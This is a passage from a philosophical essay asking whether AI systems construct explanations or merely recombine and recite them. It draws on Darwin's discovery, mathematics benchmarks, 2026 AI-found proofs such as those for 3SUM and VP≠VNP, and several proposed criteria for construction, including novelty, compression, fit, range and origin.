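Hume could count this as compounding and transposing. But the parts did not determine the result. Malthus discussed both population pressure and selective breeding in his *Essay*, and he used the limits of breeding to argue against the hope that humanity could improve without limit. Breeders in Leicestershire wanted sheep with small heads and legs, he wrote, but they could obviously never breed sheep whose heads and legs had almost vanished.

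Alfred Russel Wallace reached the same theory independently in 1858, also after thinking of Malthus. This suggests that the parts made the discovery easier for someone who was already asking how species arise. Wallace didn't need the comparison with breeding, though, and argued that domestic animals are a bad guide to nature. Historians have also questioned Darwin's account, since his notebooks suggest that this comparison became important to him only some weeks after he read Malthus.

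So the case supports both Hume and Deutsch. Darwin's parts were old, but he still had to guess how they fitted together, and he then spent much of the next twenty years looking for objections. The hard part was finding the combination. If an educated person of the time had 10,000 ideas, they could pick three of them in about 167 billion ways, and considering one set per second would have taken more than 5,000 years. Darwin and Wallace must have had some way of ignoring nearly all of these sets. That method, whatever it was, accounts for most of the achievement, and calling the result a recombination does not describe it. The same applies to creative abduction, where even a new concept is usually related to older ones.

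### Tests that withhold the combination

Researchers can teach a model the parts of a solution without showing it the combination, a control they don't have when studying historical discoveries. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses three kinds of mathematics test based on Boden's distinctions. The researchers generated problems from templates, so they controlled what a model had practiced. To test exploration, they gave it harder problems of a kind it had practiced. To test combination, they trained it on two skills separately and then set problems that needed both. To test transformation, they set problems where the usual method fails or becomes impractically long, so the model has to find a different approach.

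After training, small models from Alibaba's Qwen family improved clearly at exploration, only a little at combination, and hardly at all at transformation. The researchers also tested leading models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without further training, and these did much worse as problems became more complex. All of these models are far behind today's.

Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) learned more about what the joining requires. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, they taught Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, a set of invented operations on strings of letters. For example, if f reverses a string and g doubles each letter, someone who knows both can work out that g(f(ab)) is "bbaa". The operations had meaningless names, so their combinations could not have appeared in the model's earlier training.

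Practice with single operations did not teach the model to combine them. When the researchers rewarded it for correct answers to problems with two operations, it also became better at combinations it had not practiced, including some with three or more. Training it to imitate correct worked solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. The ability to combine operations also carried over to a different kind of task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations. This fits the *OMEGA* result, since the Qwen models had practiced their skills only separately. A model seems to need to learn how to combine skills as well as the skills themselves, and it can learn this in a general form.

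In *Beyond Memorization*, Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on problems from computer science. The models had to design finite automata that accept exactly the strings fitting a description. A finite automaton reads a string one letter at a time and accepts or rejects it at the end. Its only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in. Ninety problems came from textbooks and public websites. The researchers wrote or generated another 180 and searched for them online to make sure nobody had published them. All three models answered every factual question about automata correctly.

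| Problems | GPT-5.1 | Grok-4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 84.2% | 89.5% | 85.0% |
| New, answered directly | 20.7% | 59.1% | 29.3% |
| New, with several methods tried | 24.1% | mostly ran out of time | 54.0% |

Shelat and colleagues conclude that success on such tasks mostly reflects memorization. But the new problems were also harder, as their main example shows. All the models could design an automaton that accepts strings whose third-to-last letter is *a*, but all failed when the *fourth*-to-last letter had to be *a* and "bb" could not come before any *a*. The researchers describe the two problems as closely related, but the smallest complete automaton has 8 states for the first and 17 for the second. They classed generated problems with 13 or more states as hard, and 41 percent of the new problems were hard.

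To separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty, researchers would need to compare published and new problems with equally large automata. The models' responses to hints still offer some evidence about why they failed. When a model failed, the researchers showed it strings that its automaton handled wrongly, then told it roughly where the mistake was, and finally told it exactly what was wrong. With this help, the models eventually solved every easy problem they had failed at first, but GPT-5.1 still could not solve 54 percent of its hard ones. That is hard to attribute to a missing memory, because the model had been told what to change. A more likely cause is difficulty keeping many parts consistent at once.

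### A new algorithm from an identity of 1981

Mathematical problems that have been open for decades are a stricter test than any of these, because no training text contains the answers. In 2026, AI models solved many of them. The best evidence of how the models used existing ideas comes from the reports of mathematicians who have worked through the solutions.

The most detailed report concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The method taught in algorithms classes takes about n² steps. For decades nobody could lower the exponent, and many researchers had come to assume it was impossible. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse*, lower it to 1.9992. They also lower the exponent for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network from 3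 to 2.9995. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm, and the two researchers then simplified, strengthened and extended it.

The savings are tiny in practice, since n^0.0008 is only about 1.01 for a million numbers. But it matters for the theory that the exponents can go down at all.

Much of the argument already existed. Researchers had shown that 3SUM and the shortest-path problem both reduce to a third problem, so a fast method for the third would yield fast methods for the other two. They had usually taken this as evidence that the third problem was hard. The third problem amounts to multiplying two tables of numbers, one tall and thin and the other short and wide, when only some entries of the result are needed. Claude's algorithm modifies Don Coppersmith's 1982 multiplication method, which uses an identity Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. The modified method skips the operations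 that contribute only to unwanted entries.

Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, show why this saves work. Suppose one wanted entry is p₁q₁ + p₂q₂, which normally takes two multiplications. With p₃ = 0 and q₃ = −q₁ − q₂, one can also compute it as

Σⱼ [(x₁ + pⱼ)(yⱼ + qⱼ) + (x₂ − pⱼ)yⱼ] − (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃)

where j runs from 1 to 3. Whatever the x's and y's are, they cancel out. This takes seven multiplications instead of two, which looks like a bad bargain. But because the x's and y's can be anything, one can choose them so that the six products inside the sum also serve other entries. Only the seventh is private to this entry. In one round of the method there are k × 6^(k−1) entries and 6^k shared products, or 6/k shared products per entry. For k = 81, that makes about 1.07 multiplications per entry if all the entries are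 wanted. Repeating the round keeps the cost down even when only some of them are.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams add in a footnote that they had tried similar approaches with a different, better-known set of identities, without success. So two leading experts had the general idea and knew the literature, but still missed the right combination. Claude connected Schönhage's old identity with a purpose Schönhage did not have in mind, and nobody would call that recitation if a person had done it by hand. The connection works because the identity has gaps and regularities that let one leave out operations, which most multiplication methods lack.

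### Hidden connections and an old trick

The Riemann hypothesis, stated by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, says that certain zeros of a function related to the prime numbers lie on a single line. In October OpenAI published a model's proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far from the line the zeros can be. Experts have studied the proof closely. It uses hidden connections between old concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

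The roles were reversed for *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ[i]* (2026), where a human author supplied the idea, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first proof, and the author improved it.

In November Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979. It concerns two numbers that one can calculate from a square table. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are fast ways to compute the determinant of a large table using only additions and multiplications. The two proofs establish that there are none for the permanent. As the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that an n × n table needs at least roughly

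2^((log n)^(4/3))

operations, leaving out a constant in the exponent. Any polynomial nᵏ equals 2^(k log n), so the bound overtakes it once log n is larger than k³.

Fortnow recognizes the main parts of the proof. The proof adapts a tool of Volker Strassen's to split the problem into two cases, then settles one with an argument about the rank of a table and the other by diagonalization. Georg Cantor used diagonalization in 1891 to show that no list contains all infinite sequences of digits. The method builds a sequence that differs from the first sequence on the list in its first place, from the second in its second place, and so on, so it cannot be on the list. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls diagonalization "the oldest trick in the book". He adds that a highly nontrivial compression step comes before it in both proofs, and that he did not yet understand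 much of either proof.

The Cambridge computer scientist Tom Gur, however, thinks the same result goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before, according to 张 (2026), in the Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. He and Fortnow may not disagree, because mathematicians use the word "technique" both for diagonalization, which is old, and for a way of compressing the problem until diagonalization works on it, which can be new. A proof can count as a recombination when it is described in large pieces such as "a rank argument", and still count as an invention if nobody had made that argument for this purpose before.

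The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in November, is more famous but provides less evidence about recombination. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, writes that no human has read the proof. She thinks it almost certainly contains new connections between branches of mathematics, or even new techniques, but nobody knows where they are.

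### How far recombination reaches

In mathematics, the proofs that experts have examined show that recombining known ideas can produce results that the people who knew those ideas best had failed to find for decades. A machine that "only" recombines is therefore not limited to minor discoveries. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch made this point as a joke in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), writing that AI is "merely combining known ideas" and writing them up badly, unlike most mathematicians, who have new ideas and write them up well.

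It is less clear how the models find the right combination. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that an unreleased version of Claude generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about sixty copies of itself to work on them. In August it proved that more than 66 percent of the zeros in question lie on Riemann's line, up from about 42 percent. This process is closer to Deutsch's picture of conjecture and criticism than to retrieval. But 600 is a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of known ideas, so the model must also have had some way to pick out ones worth trying.

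*Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) points out that when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October, its model had solved under 10 percent of the problems it was given. The most famous open question in computer science, whether P equals NP, remains unsolved. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow says he believes it requires new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. He also admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI finding proofs at all within five years. If the problem is solved, his prediction will be hard to judge, because people will again be able to describe the proof in pieces large enough to look familiar.

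Felin and Holweg, and Chomsky and his co-authors, wrote about theories of the world, whereas mathematics is a favorable case for machines. The computer language Lean can check every step of a proof, so a model can generate thousands of guesses and have them all tested on a computer. Darwin had no such check and had to ask pigeon breeders, study barnacles and read about fossils. The closest this year's results come to a theory of the world is a candidate theory of quantum gravity that Pagel mentions, which a physicist developed over months with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Because they went back and forth so much, it is hard to tell which parts the physicist joined and which the model did.

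### Whether a proof explains

A result can be new and certain without anyone understanding why it holds. For example, the sum of the numbers from 1 to n is n(n + 1)/2. One can prove this by induction, which means checking the formula for n = 1 and then showing that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. This proof gives little idea of where the formula comes from. One can also pair the first number with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on. From 1 to 100 there are 50 pairs that each add up to 101, so the sum is 5,050. The philosopher Marc Lange argued in 2009 that proofs by induction generally do not explain their conclusions. Other philosophers disagree, but most people who see both proofs feel that the second explains more.

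The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case, at 17.4 million lines of Lean. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, reports that an AI also wrote a draft in ordinary mathematical language, but that it ran to 250,000 pages and Alpöge considered it "slop" that he shouldn't inflict on mathematicians. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, predicts that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, and that this will probably take years.

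The Lean code contains every step of the proof, but that isn't enough to make it an explanation, because millions of those steps may have nothing to do with why the hypothesis is true and the code doesn't indicate which ones matter. By the definition of construction, explaining a fact requires working out which considerations bear on it, while a proof only has to include enough of them. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with a remark by the mathematician Bill Thurston that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

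Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, draws a related distinction between two models of progress. In the checklist model, mathematics advances by settling the problems that people have listed as important. In the model she calls generative encounter, mathematics is open-ended, and what counts as progress depends partly on human purposes and experience. By the checklist model, 2026 was the best year in the history of mathematics, but the generative encounter model is harder to apply to a proof that nobody has read.

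Unreadable proofs can be avoided, however. One critic, in *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026), calls most of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts unreadable, and Gasarch agrees that even experts found them hard to read. But when Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of one of the proofs, he got one, so some of the trouble comes from what the models were asked to produce. Rewarding a model for correct proofs does not discourage detours that leave the proof correct.

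The 3SUM result shows what must happen for a proof to become an explanation. Karingula and Lovett accepted weaker exponents to get a simpler argument, and found that the result depends only on the fact that many entries can share the same few products. A reader can then work out why the method would fail with an identity that didn't allow such sharing. A large group of AI agents looked for simplifications, and ChatGPT and Codex also helped, so models took part in the explaining too. Nobody has yet turned the 17.4 million lines into an explanation in this way.

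## Where could a principled line be drawn?

Nobody could have recited Claude's 3SUM algorithm before Claude found it. But most explanations that people ask for already exist, often in hundreds of versions, so historical novelty can't separate recitation from construction in ordinary cases. There are at least seven other criteria, and one can compare them by applying each to the same six cases. All six produce a correct explanation of why the metal bench in the sauna feels hotter than the wooden one:

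- A *verbatim reciter* has learned a textbook paragraph about hot steel by heart and repeats it.
- *Block's machine* looks up a finished reply to everything the judge has typed so far.
- A *phrase program* picks each word according to how often it followed the previous two words in a collection of texts. This time, by luck, the words form a correct explanation.
- A *template student* has memorized "Compare the bench with your skin. If the bench is …, heat flows … the hand, and metal feels … because it carries heat faster." She compares 80 °C with 33 °C and fills the gaps.
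- An *experienced teacher* worked the explanation out for herself years ago and has given it to every class since, in nearly the same words.
- A *language model* answers the question, and nobody has looked at what happened inside it.

Hardly anyone would say that the reciter, Block's machine or the phrase program constructs an explanation, so a criterion that any of them meets has a problem. People disagree about the student, the teacher and the model.

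### New wording

One could call an answer a construction if enough of its wording is new. Researchers measure this by cutting a text into overlapping sequences of n words and counting those that never occur in the training data:

originality(n) = n-word sequences absent from the training data / all n-word sequences in the text

The best argument for this criterion is that a system cannot copy a sentence it has never stored.

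There is good evidence that language models produce new wording. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) found that models of the time reused short sequences more than people did. In one comparison, 17 to 22 percent of the models' three-word sequences were new, against 31 percent in human text. But most of the models' five-word sequences were new, as were almost all of their sequences longer than six words. Merrill, Elazar and Smith found in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG* (2024) that larger models produce less new wording than smaller ones, so new wording doesn't simply increase with ability.

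A random string of words would get a perfect score, however. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, therefore combine originality o with a quality score q, both between 0 and 1:

novelty = 2oq / (o + q)

On a score that combines novelty and quality, nonsense that is 95 percent new and has a quality of 0.1 gets only 0.18, while a text with 0.6 on both counts gets 0.6. The tests used small models whose training data anyone can search, and the tasks were to write story endings, lines of poetry and solutions to practical problems that require using ordinary objects in unusual ways. The reference answers supplied with the tasks stood in for human writing. In the poetry, 70.5 percent of the five-word sequences from OLMo-7B-Instruct were new, against 35.8 percent in the reference lines, and the quality was about equal.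 In the practical problems, the model's wording was almost as new as that of the reference answers (55.9 against 60.1 percent), but its quality was much lower, at 0.62 against 0.91. Making the models choose words more randomly raised originality but eventually ruined the quality.

The quality score filters out nonsense but not paraphrase. A memorized passage of 25 words contains 21 five-word sequences. Replacing three widely spaced words with synonyms can change 15 of them, which makes the text 71 percent new by this measure. The template student gets the same credit for filling three gaps whether she compared the temperatures or guessed. The phrase program also passes, because only its three-word sequences have to come from its texts. The teacher fails, although she understands the subject better than anyone else on the list. New wording can therefore show that a system didn't copy a text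 word for word, but not that it worked anything out.

### Compression

Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, describes a fellow graduate student who prepared for a logic exam by memorizing an entire proof that a formal system is sound, meaning that it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. If he had forgotten even one trivial step, he would have been lost. A seasoned logician may remember only the general plan and the rules of the system, and rebuild the rest.

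Wilkenfeld concludes that understanding *is* compression. One person understands a thing better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description. That information has to include some sense of what is relevant, since a person who can produce many facts but can't tell which ones matter understands less than someone who produces fewer, more relevant facts.

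This is a good account of what the verbatim reciter lacks, and it treats the teacher fairly. Wilkenfeld has memorized the multiplication table up to 12, but he can also rebuild it from addition, so having memorized it doesn't count against him. Likewise, the teacher has memorized a speech but could explain without it.

However, a proof can be made shorter to store without becoming easier to understand, for example by adding a rule for a string of symbols that keeps recurring in it. Wilkenfeld replies that people wouldn't really encode proofs this way. But he grants that it would be a fine method for a computer, so his reply doesn't show that a language model wouldn't use it.

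Even people can compress too much. "Metal always feels more extreme than wood" is shorter than the three fragments about the benches and gives the right result for both the cold morning and the sauna, but it leaves out the reason. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) discusses a similar loss in a formal logic of understanding. Suppose lightning, arson, a campfire or a faulty power line caused a forest fire. The explanation "one of these four" fits every possibility but doesn't specify which one started this fire. Wei's system therefore gives such combined explanations a lower grade than the ones they combine.

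### Measuring what a model has memorized

Compression also offers a way to put a number on memorization. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, ask how much a trained model shortens the encoding of a particular text x, beyond what general knowledge of such texts would achieve:

memorization of x = H(x | reference) − H(x | reference and model)

H(x | y) is the number of bits needed to encode x given y. The reference is another model, usually one trained on much more text, that represents what can be learned in general. If the reference gives a passage a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, encoding it takes 100 bits. If the trained model gives it 2⁻⁶⁰, encoding takes 60 bits, and the model has memorized 40 bits about that passage. If the reference also needs only 60 bits, the model has memorized nothing specific to the passage. The paper's example is a training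 text that gives the value of 2¹⁰⁰, a 31-digit number. A model that can multiply can easily predict those digits, and this shouldn't count as memorizing them.

Researchers measured how much a model can memorize by training small ones on random sequences, which contain nothing to generalize. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight, and training them on more data didn't raise that limit. If the figure holds for larger models, one with 8 billion weights can store about 29 billion bits. Meta trained its model of that size on some 15 trillion tokens, so the model could have stored an average of about 0.002 bits per token. Shieber's argument shows that nobody can store an answer to every possible question, and this measurement shows that a real model can't even store most of what it has read.

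Morris and colleagues also gave models the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether they continued it exactly. With a large training set with no duplicates, the models completed training passages about as often as unseen ones, so all the successes were due to generalization. An exact match with a training text therefore does not prove that a model recited it, just as new wording does not prove that it constructed anything.

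The measure has a serious weakness with familiar explanations. Real training data contain thousands of versions of the claim that metal conducts heat away from the hand. Any reference model will also have learned that sentence and will predict it easily, so the measured memorization will be close to zero. A model that recited the sentence word for word would therefore look as if it had generalized. The measure detects memorization of what is peculiar to one text, but people also often recite material that many texts share.

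### A definition that counts outputs

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, goes further and turns the ratio of answers to storage into a definition:

intelligence density = log₂ N / C

A system memorizes a subject if a full description of the system, measured in bits, has to get longer as the number of independent outputs it can produce grows. It knows the subject if the description stays the same length while the number of correct outputs grows without limit.

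Choi calculates the density of a version of Block's machine that covers 100-word conversations drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The machine has 10⁴⁰⁰ entries of about 1,300 bits each, so C is about 10⁴⁰³. The logarithm of N is about 1,300, which gives a density of 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. Choi reaches the opposite verdict on a general method for multiplying, because the same few rules cover numbers of any length. An electronic circuit that adds falls in between. Adding numbers twice as long takes about twice as many parts, so the circuit's density stays level, and Choi says that it computes without knowing.

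The definition handles Block's machine well, but it is awkward for explanations that depend on facts. In the earlier example, a person has memorized a fragment for each of ten materials and ten settings. If every stored item takes 100 bits and we count her 100 explanations as independent, her density is log₂ 100 / 2,000, or about 0.003. Someone who stored the 100 explanations whole would score about 0.0007. With a thousand materials and a thousand settings, the scores fall to 0.0001 and 0.0000002. The person with the fragments scores far higher, but both scores approach zero as materials and settings are added, so both people are memorizing by Choi's definition. Yet anyone who explains how materials feel has to store something about each of them, because nobody can work out by thought alone how steel handles heat.

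If the subject is limited to steel and wood but includes every possible temperature, the template student knows it, because one short rule covers unlimited cases. Choi thinks the verdict should depend on the subject, since a system is always intelligent about something. But then we have to decide which range of cases matters before the formula can help, and making that decision was much of what we wanted a criterion for.

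On any of these versions, the reciter and Block's machine fail, and so does the phrase program, because its output is endless but rarely correct. The teacher passes, and so does the student where temperatures are concerned. The language model must have compressed most of what it learned, but we can infer little about one answer from a figure for the whole model, and an explanation as common as this one is probably an exception.

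### Common causal structure

If common causal structure is the only condition, the phrase program counts as constructing explanations. It uses its record of what follows "bench feels" in every answer that contains those words, so raising the frequency of "cold" in that record changes all of those answers.

The shared state evidently has to concern benches and skin, not just words. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that together are enough for a system to represent some feature of the world:

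- an internal state carries information about the feature;
- the system is able to use that information;
- using it enables the system to behave in a reliable way where the feature is concerned;
- the state is part of the mechanism that produces this behavior.

An internal state carries information about something if it reduces uncertainty about it. Suppose the bench is hotter than the skin in half of all questions, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. An internal state that correctly indicates whether the bench is hotter 90 percent of the time leaves 0.47 bits, so it carries 0.53 bits of information. Yetman's other conditions exclude information that isn't used. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the streets, but someone who can only use it to soak up spilled milk isn't using that information to navigate.

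If the feature is "the bench is hotter than the skin", the phrase program fails because it has no state that represents this. The template student passes because the result of her comparison determines how she fills every gap. The teacher fails, at least while giving her usual speech. She has the knowledge, but if she came to believe that heat flows from cold things to hot ones, she might well finish the familiar explanation before noticing the conflict.

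Yetman argues that representations, rather than memorization and a randomized form of table lookup, drive the behavior of language models in at least some cases. The experiment that replaced Texas with California supports this for state capitals. To test this for the sauna question, researchers would have to find the comparison inside the model and reverse it.

Passing isn't enough for construction, though. Yetman deliberately avoids tying representation to success. A traveler who always holds her map upside down will reliably get lost, but she is still using the map to choose her route. Likewise, someone could correctly register that the bench is hotter and use that comparison in every answer, but always wrongly conclude from it that metal must feel colder.

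### Fit to the explanandum

That person's explanation lacks fit. An explanation fits a case, in the relevant sense, if the explainer chose, altered or rejected its pieces because of what the case required. SWALE met this condition when it replaced jogging with racing and discarded the oats. Fit is close to the definition of construction itself. This is the criterion's main strength, but also a reason for suspicion, since we still need a test for whether the explainer made those choices because of what the case required.

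Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, offer a line that we can adapt, based on whether a process is causally sensitive to some property of the texts it learned from. Under their rough test, a process is sensitive if its output would reliably have the property if the texts had it, and would lack the property if the texts lacked it. They warn that the test is neither necessary nor sufficient.

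For explanations, we can vary the question instead of the training texts. If the bench were at 10 °C instead of 80 °C, the explainer should replace "into the hand" with "out of the hand". If somebody had painted the bench blue, the explanation should stay the same. The verbatim reciter fails the first test, and people who are easily distracted by irrelevant details fail the second.

However, Block's machine passes both parts, because its programmers wrote a suitable reply for the cold bench, the hot bench and the blue one. The programmers compared the bench with skin, while the machine only compares what the judge typed with what is on its tapes. Applying the criterion properly means asking what determines the content of the reply after the question arrives. In the machine, nothing about heat does. Fit is therefore a property of the process that produces the reply, and varying the questions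 gives only indirect evidence of it.

Following a memorized rule for choosing doesn't make the choice itself a recitation. The student's template includes the instruction to compare the bench with her skin, but she still has to find out which is warmer, and the answer can differ between a cold morning and a sauna. A sceptic might object that she recites the choice along with everything else, because the rule is part of the template. But every explainer follows some rule that she didn't invent on the spot, so by that standard nobody would ever construct an explanation.

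But the sceptic is right that the student relied on the textbook's author to decide which comparison matters. She deserves partial credit for working out one connection herself, though someone who arrived at the comparison unaided would deserve more.

The teacher is a harder case to classify. She picks the right speech for the question, but the verbatim reciter can likewise pick the right page of a textbook. Unlike the reciter, she is also listening. If a pupil mentioned that the bather had just climbed out of an ice bath, she would stop and change the explanation, while the reciter would carry on. When nothing unusual comes up, she only notices that the old explanation still fits, so it seems reasonable to say that she checks it and doesn't construct a new one.

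Whether the language model constructs an explanation is an open question, and the answer probably varies from one occasion to another. If the model first works out that heat enters the hand and picks "hotter" for that reason, it constructs that part of the explanation. If the word "sauna" just makes "hotter" more likely, it doesn't, even though both processes produce the same sentence.

### Range

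The criterion of range requires that the resources used to produce an explanation also produce correct answers about what would have happened under different conditions. For example, a bather who understands why a metal seat burned her should be able to say what would have happened if she had sat somewhere else. The criterion is practical because anyone can apply it by asking more questions, as Feynman did in Rio.

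The choice of questions matters more than their number. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, discusses the philosopher Hu's example of a child who pushes a toy car. If she has no idea what would have happened without her push, it seems wrong to say she knows that the push made the car move. Hu concludes that even simply knowing a cause requires being able to answer "what if" questions. Morita replies that such questions are too easy, because anyone who grasps what the word "cause" means can infer that without the cause there would have been no effect. "What if the bench hadn't been metal?" is such a question, and the verbatim reciter could answer it from his paragraph.

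Answering harder questions requires knowing *how* the cause works. In another of Morita's examples, an expert tells a homeowner that old 9-volt batteries in the basement started a fire. The homeowner knows the cause but may still be unable to say whether smaller AA batteries would have done the same, or whether tape over the terminals would have helped.

One such question is how hot the sauna's wooden bench would feel if someone covered it with kitchen foil. The foil is metal, so the template student will answer that it feels much hotter than bare wood. But ordinary foil is about 16 micrometers thick and holds very little heat. By the time it has cooled to skin temperature, it has warmed the outer half millimeter of skin by about one degree, so the covered bench will feel roughly like bare wood. The teacher can work this out because she understands the role of stored heat, though she never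 mentions it in her speech, while the student's template doesn't account for thickness.

Range is an imperfect criterion in both directions. Block's machine answers all of these questions correctly, and only the words "the resources behind an explanation" exclude it, because each of its answers comes from a separate entry. That clause brings back the requirement of common causal structure, which nobody can check by conversation alone. A person can also construct a good explanation of one case and be unable to extend it. A child who reasons for the first time that the hot bench pushes heat into her hand has worked something out, even if she can't explain the foil. The strongest current models would probably answer most questions about benches, but they may have stored answers to many of them, so only the unusual questions are worth asking.

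### Command of the reasons

The philosopher Alison Hills proposed in 2016 that understanding why something is so consists largely of a set of abilities, which she called cognitive control. If p is the fact and q is the reason for it, a person who understands why p can, in the right circumstances:

- follow someone else's explanation of why p;
- explain why p in her own words;
- conclude that p from the information that q;
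- draw a similar conclusion, p\*, from a similar reason, q\*;
- give q as the reason when told that p;
- give q\* as the reason when told that p\*.

She must also believe that p, and that q is why p is true. In the cold morning example, p is that the metal bench feels colder and q is that it draws heat from the hand faster. The sauna example supplies p\* and q\*. The list is more demanding than range because it covers reasoning from the reason to the fact and from the fact back to the reason.

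The reciter can do some of this. He can give the reason when told that the metal feels hotter, but he fails when the case changes. "In her own words" is the weakest item, because a patchwriter can satisfy it by swapping in synonyms. A pupil can also satisfy it with what Taber and Watts, according to Science-Education-Research, call a pseudo-explanation, a statement with the form of an explanation but no scientific substance. "The metal feels hotter because of its heat" would be one.

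The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues against Hills that the abilities Hills associates with understanding aren't special to it, because ordinary knowledge also takes skill. A good detective, for example, knows that something happened only because he can distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones. Morita answers with the example of Alice, who reads in a trustworthy chemistry book that ammonia molecules are polar (slightly more negative on one side) because they are shaped like a pyramid. Alice judged her source well, so she knows the reason. But if someone tells her that water molecules are bent, she may not realize that they are polar too. Judging a source is a different skill from inferring a fact from the reason for it, and only the second skill lets her extend what she learned about ammonia to other molecules.

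*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects instead that the list is incomplete because, at least in ethics, it can't account for the importance of first-hand experience. If that carries over to sauna benches, a person who has burned her hand understands something that no set of inferences supplies. But this probably doesn't affect whether she can construct the explanation, since people who have never visited a sauna can construct it too.

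Morita's most useful point here is that we judge whether someone *knows* a thing by how she came to believe it, but whether she *understands* it by what she can do now. Hills's list describes these present abilities, and Hills allows that someone may have gained them by luck, so the list cannot settle where a particular explanation came from. The teacher has every ability on the list and is reciting. The student has most of them as long as only the temperatures vary. Block's machine could display them all in conversation, and fails only if we deny that it believes anything. The verdict on a language model depends on the same dispute about belief, which seems a strange basis for answering the sauna question.

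### Origin

Under the criterion of origin, a system constructs an explanation only if the explanation did not come from somebody else, even if the system does everything else right. This criterion accounts for our reaction to plagiarism and to Block's chess player with the two grandmasters.

Lederman and Mahowald examine the view, popularized by the psychologist Alison Gopnik, that language models are "cultural technologies" like libraries or photocopiers, which pass on what people have written but have no beliefs or intentions of their own. They call their version of this view bibliotechnism. Language models' ability to produce new text seems to be a problem for it, because photocopiers only reproduce existing text.

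One argument that a language model's sentences can have meaning starts with a very simple program. The program swaps any name in a sentence for another name from its data, so "Shakespeare was born in 1564" may become "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, and perhaps nobody has ever written it, but it means something. Its words get their meaning from the people who used them before, and its structure comes from the original sentence. On this account, a language model's sentences can inherit meaning in a similar way, because the model reliably turns intelligible training text into intelligible output.

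The phrase program does worse. When a program of this type writes "Shakespeare wrote plays", it may pick "plays" only because that word often follows "wrote", so only "wrote" connects "plays" to "Shakespeare". Lederman and Mahowald judge that the longer sentences of such programs probably mean nothing, like letters the wind has blown into the sand. If they are right, the phrase program's lucky paragraph about the sauna isn't even an explanation in the sense of a text, let alone one the program constructed.

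An explanation can be new even if the meaning of every word in it is borrowed. "Plato was born in 1564" uses only inherited meanings but makes a claim found in none of its sources. A model could likewise use only inherited words to produce an explanation that nobody had given. An explanation can also be intelligible but wrong, such as "the metal bench draws heat out of the hand in a sauna". So someone who accepts that language models are libraries can still ask whether the models fit their explanations to the case.

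Lederman and Mahowald themselves doubt that the library view is correct. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and tell the story. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", a leader of the French Revolution who was executed and is recognizably Robespierre. Nobody in the training data had used that name for Robespierre, so the name can't have inherited its reference from there. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the reference might come from the people who rated the model's answers in training, from its creators, from the user or from the reader, and find difficulties with each. If a random process had typed the request, for instance, the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre, although no user had intended anything. Crediting the model with beliefs and intentions would solve the problem, and some philosophers would allow this if it explains the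 model's behavior well enough.

Similarly, one could invent a material called zorb, tell the model that its effusivity is 5,000, and ask how a zorb bench would feel in the sauna. By the contact formula, the skin would reach about 71 °C, close to the temperature for steel and far above that for wood. No one has written about zorb, so the model must apply the physics to it on its own, although other people worked out the physics. Most human explanations also apply other people's principles in this way.

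If origin is the test, the teacher fully qualifies because she once worked the explanation out, even though she no longer does so when she gives it. It doesn't matter that textbooks already contained it. Wallace likewise worked out natural selection himself, although Darwin had already described it in his notebooks. The verbatim reciter's answer comes from the textbook's author, and the answer Block's machine gives comes from its programmers. The student shares credit with whoever wrote her template. The language model shares credit with the people who wrote its training texts, but nobody can work out the proportions for an answer this common.

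### Where the criteria conflict

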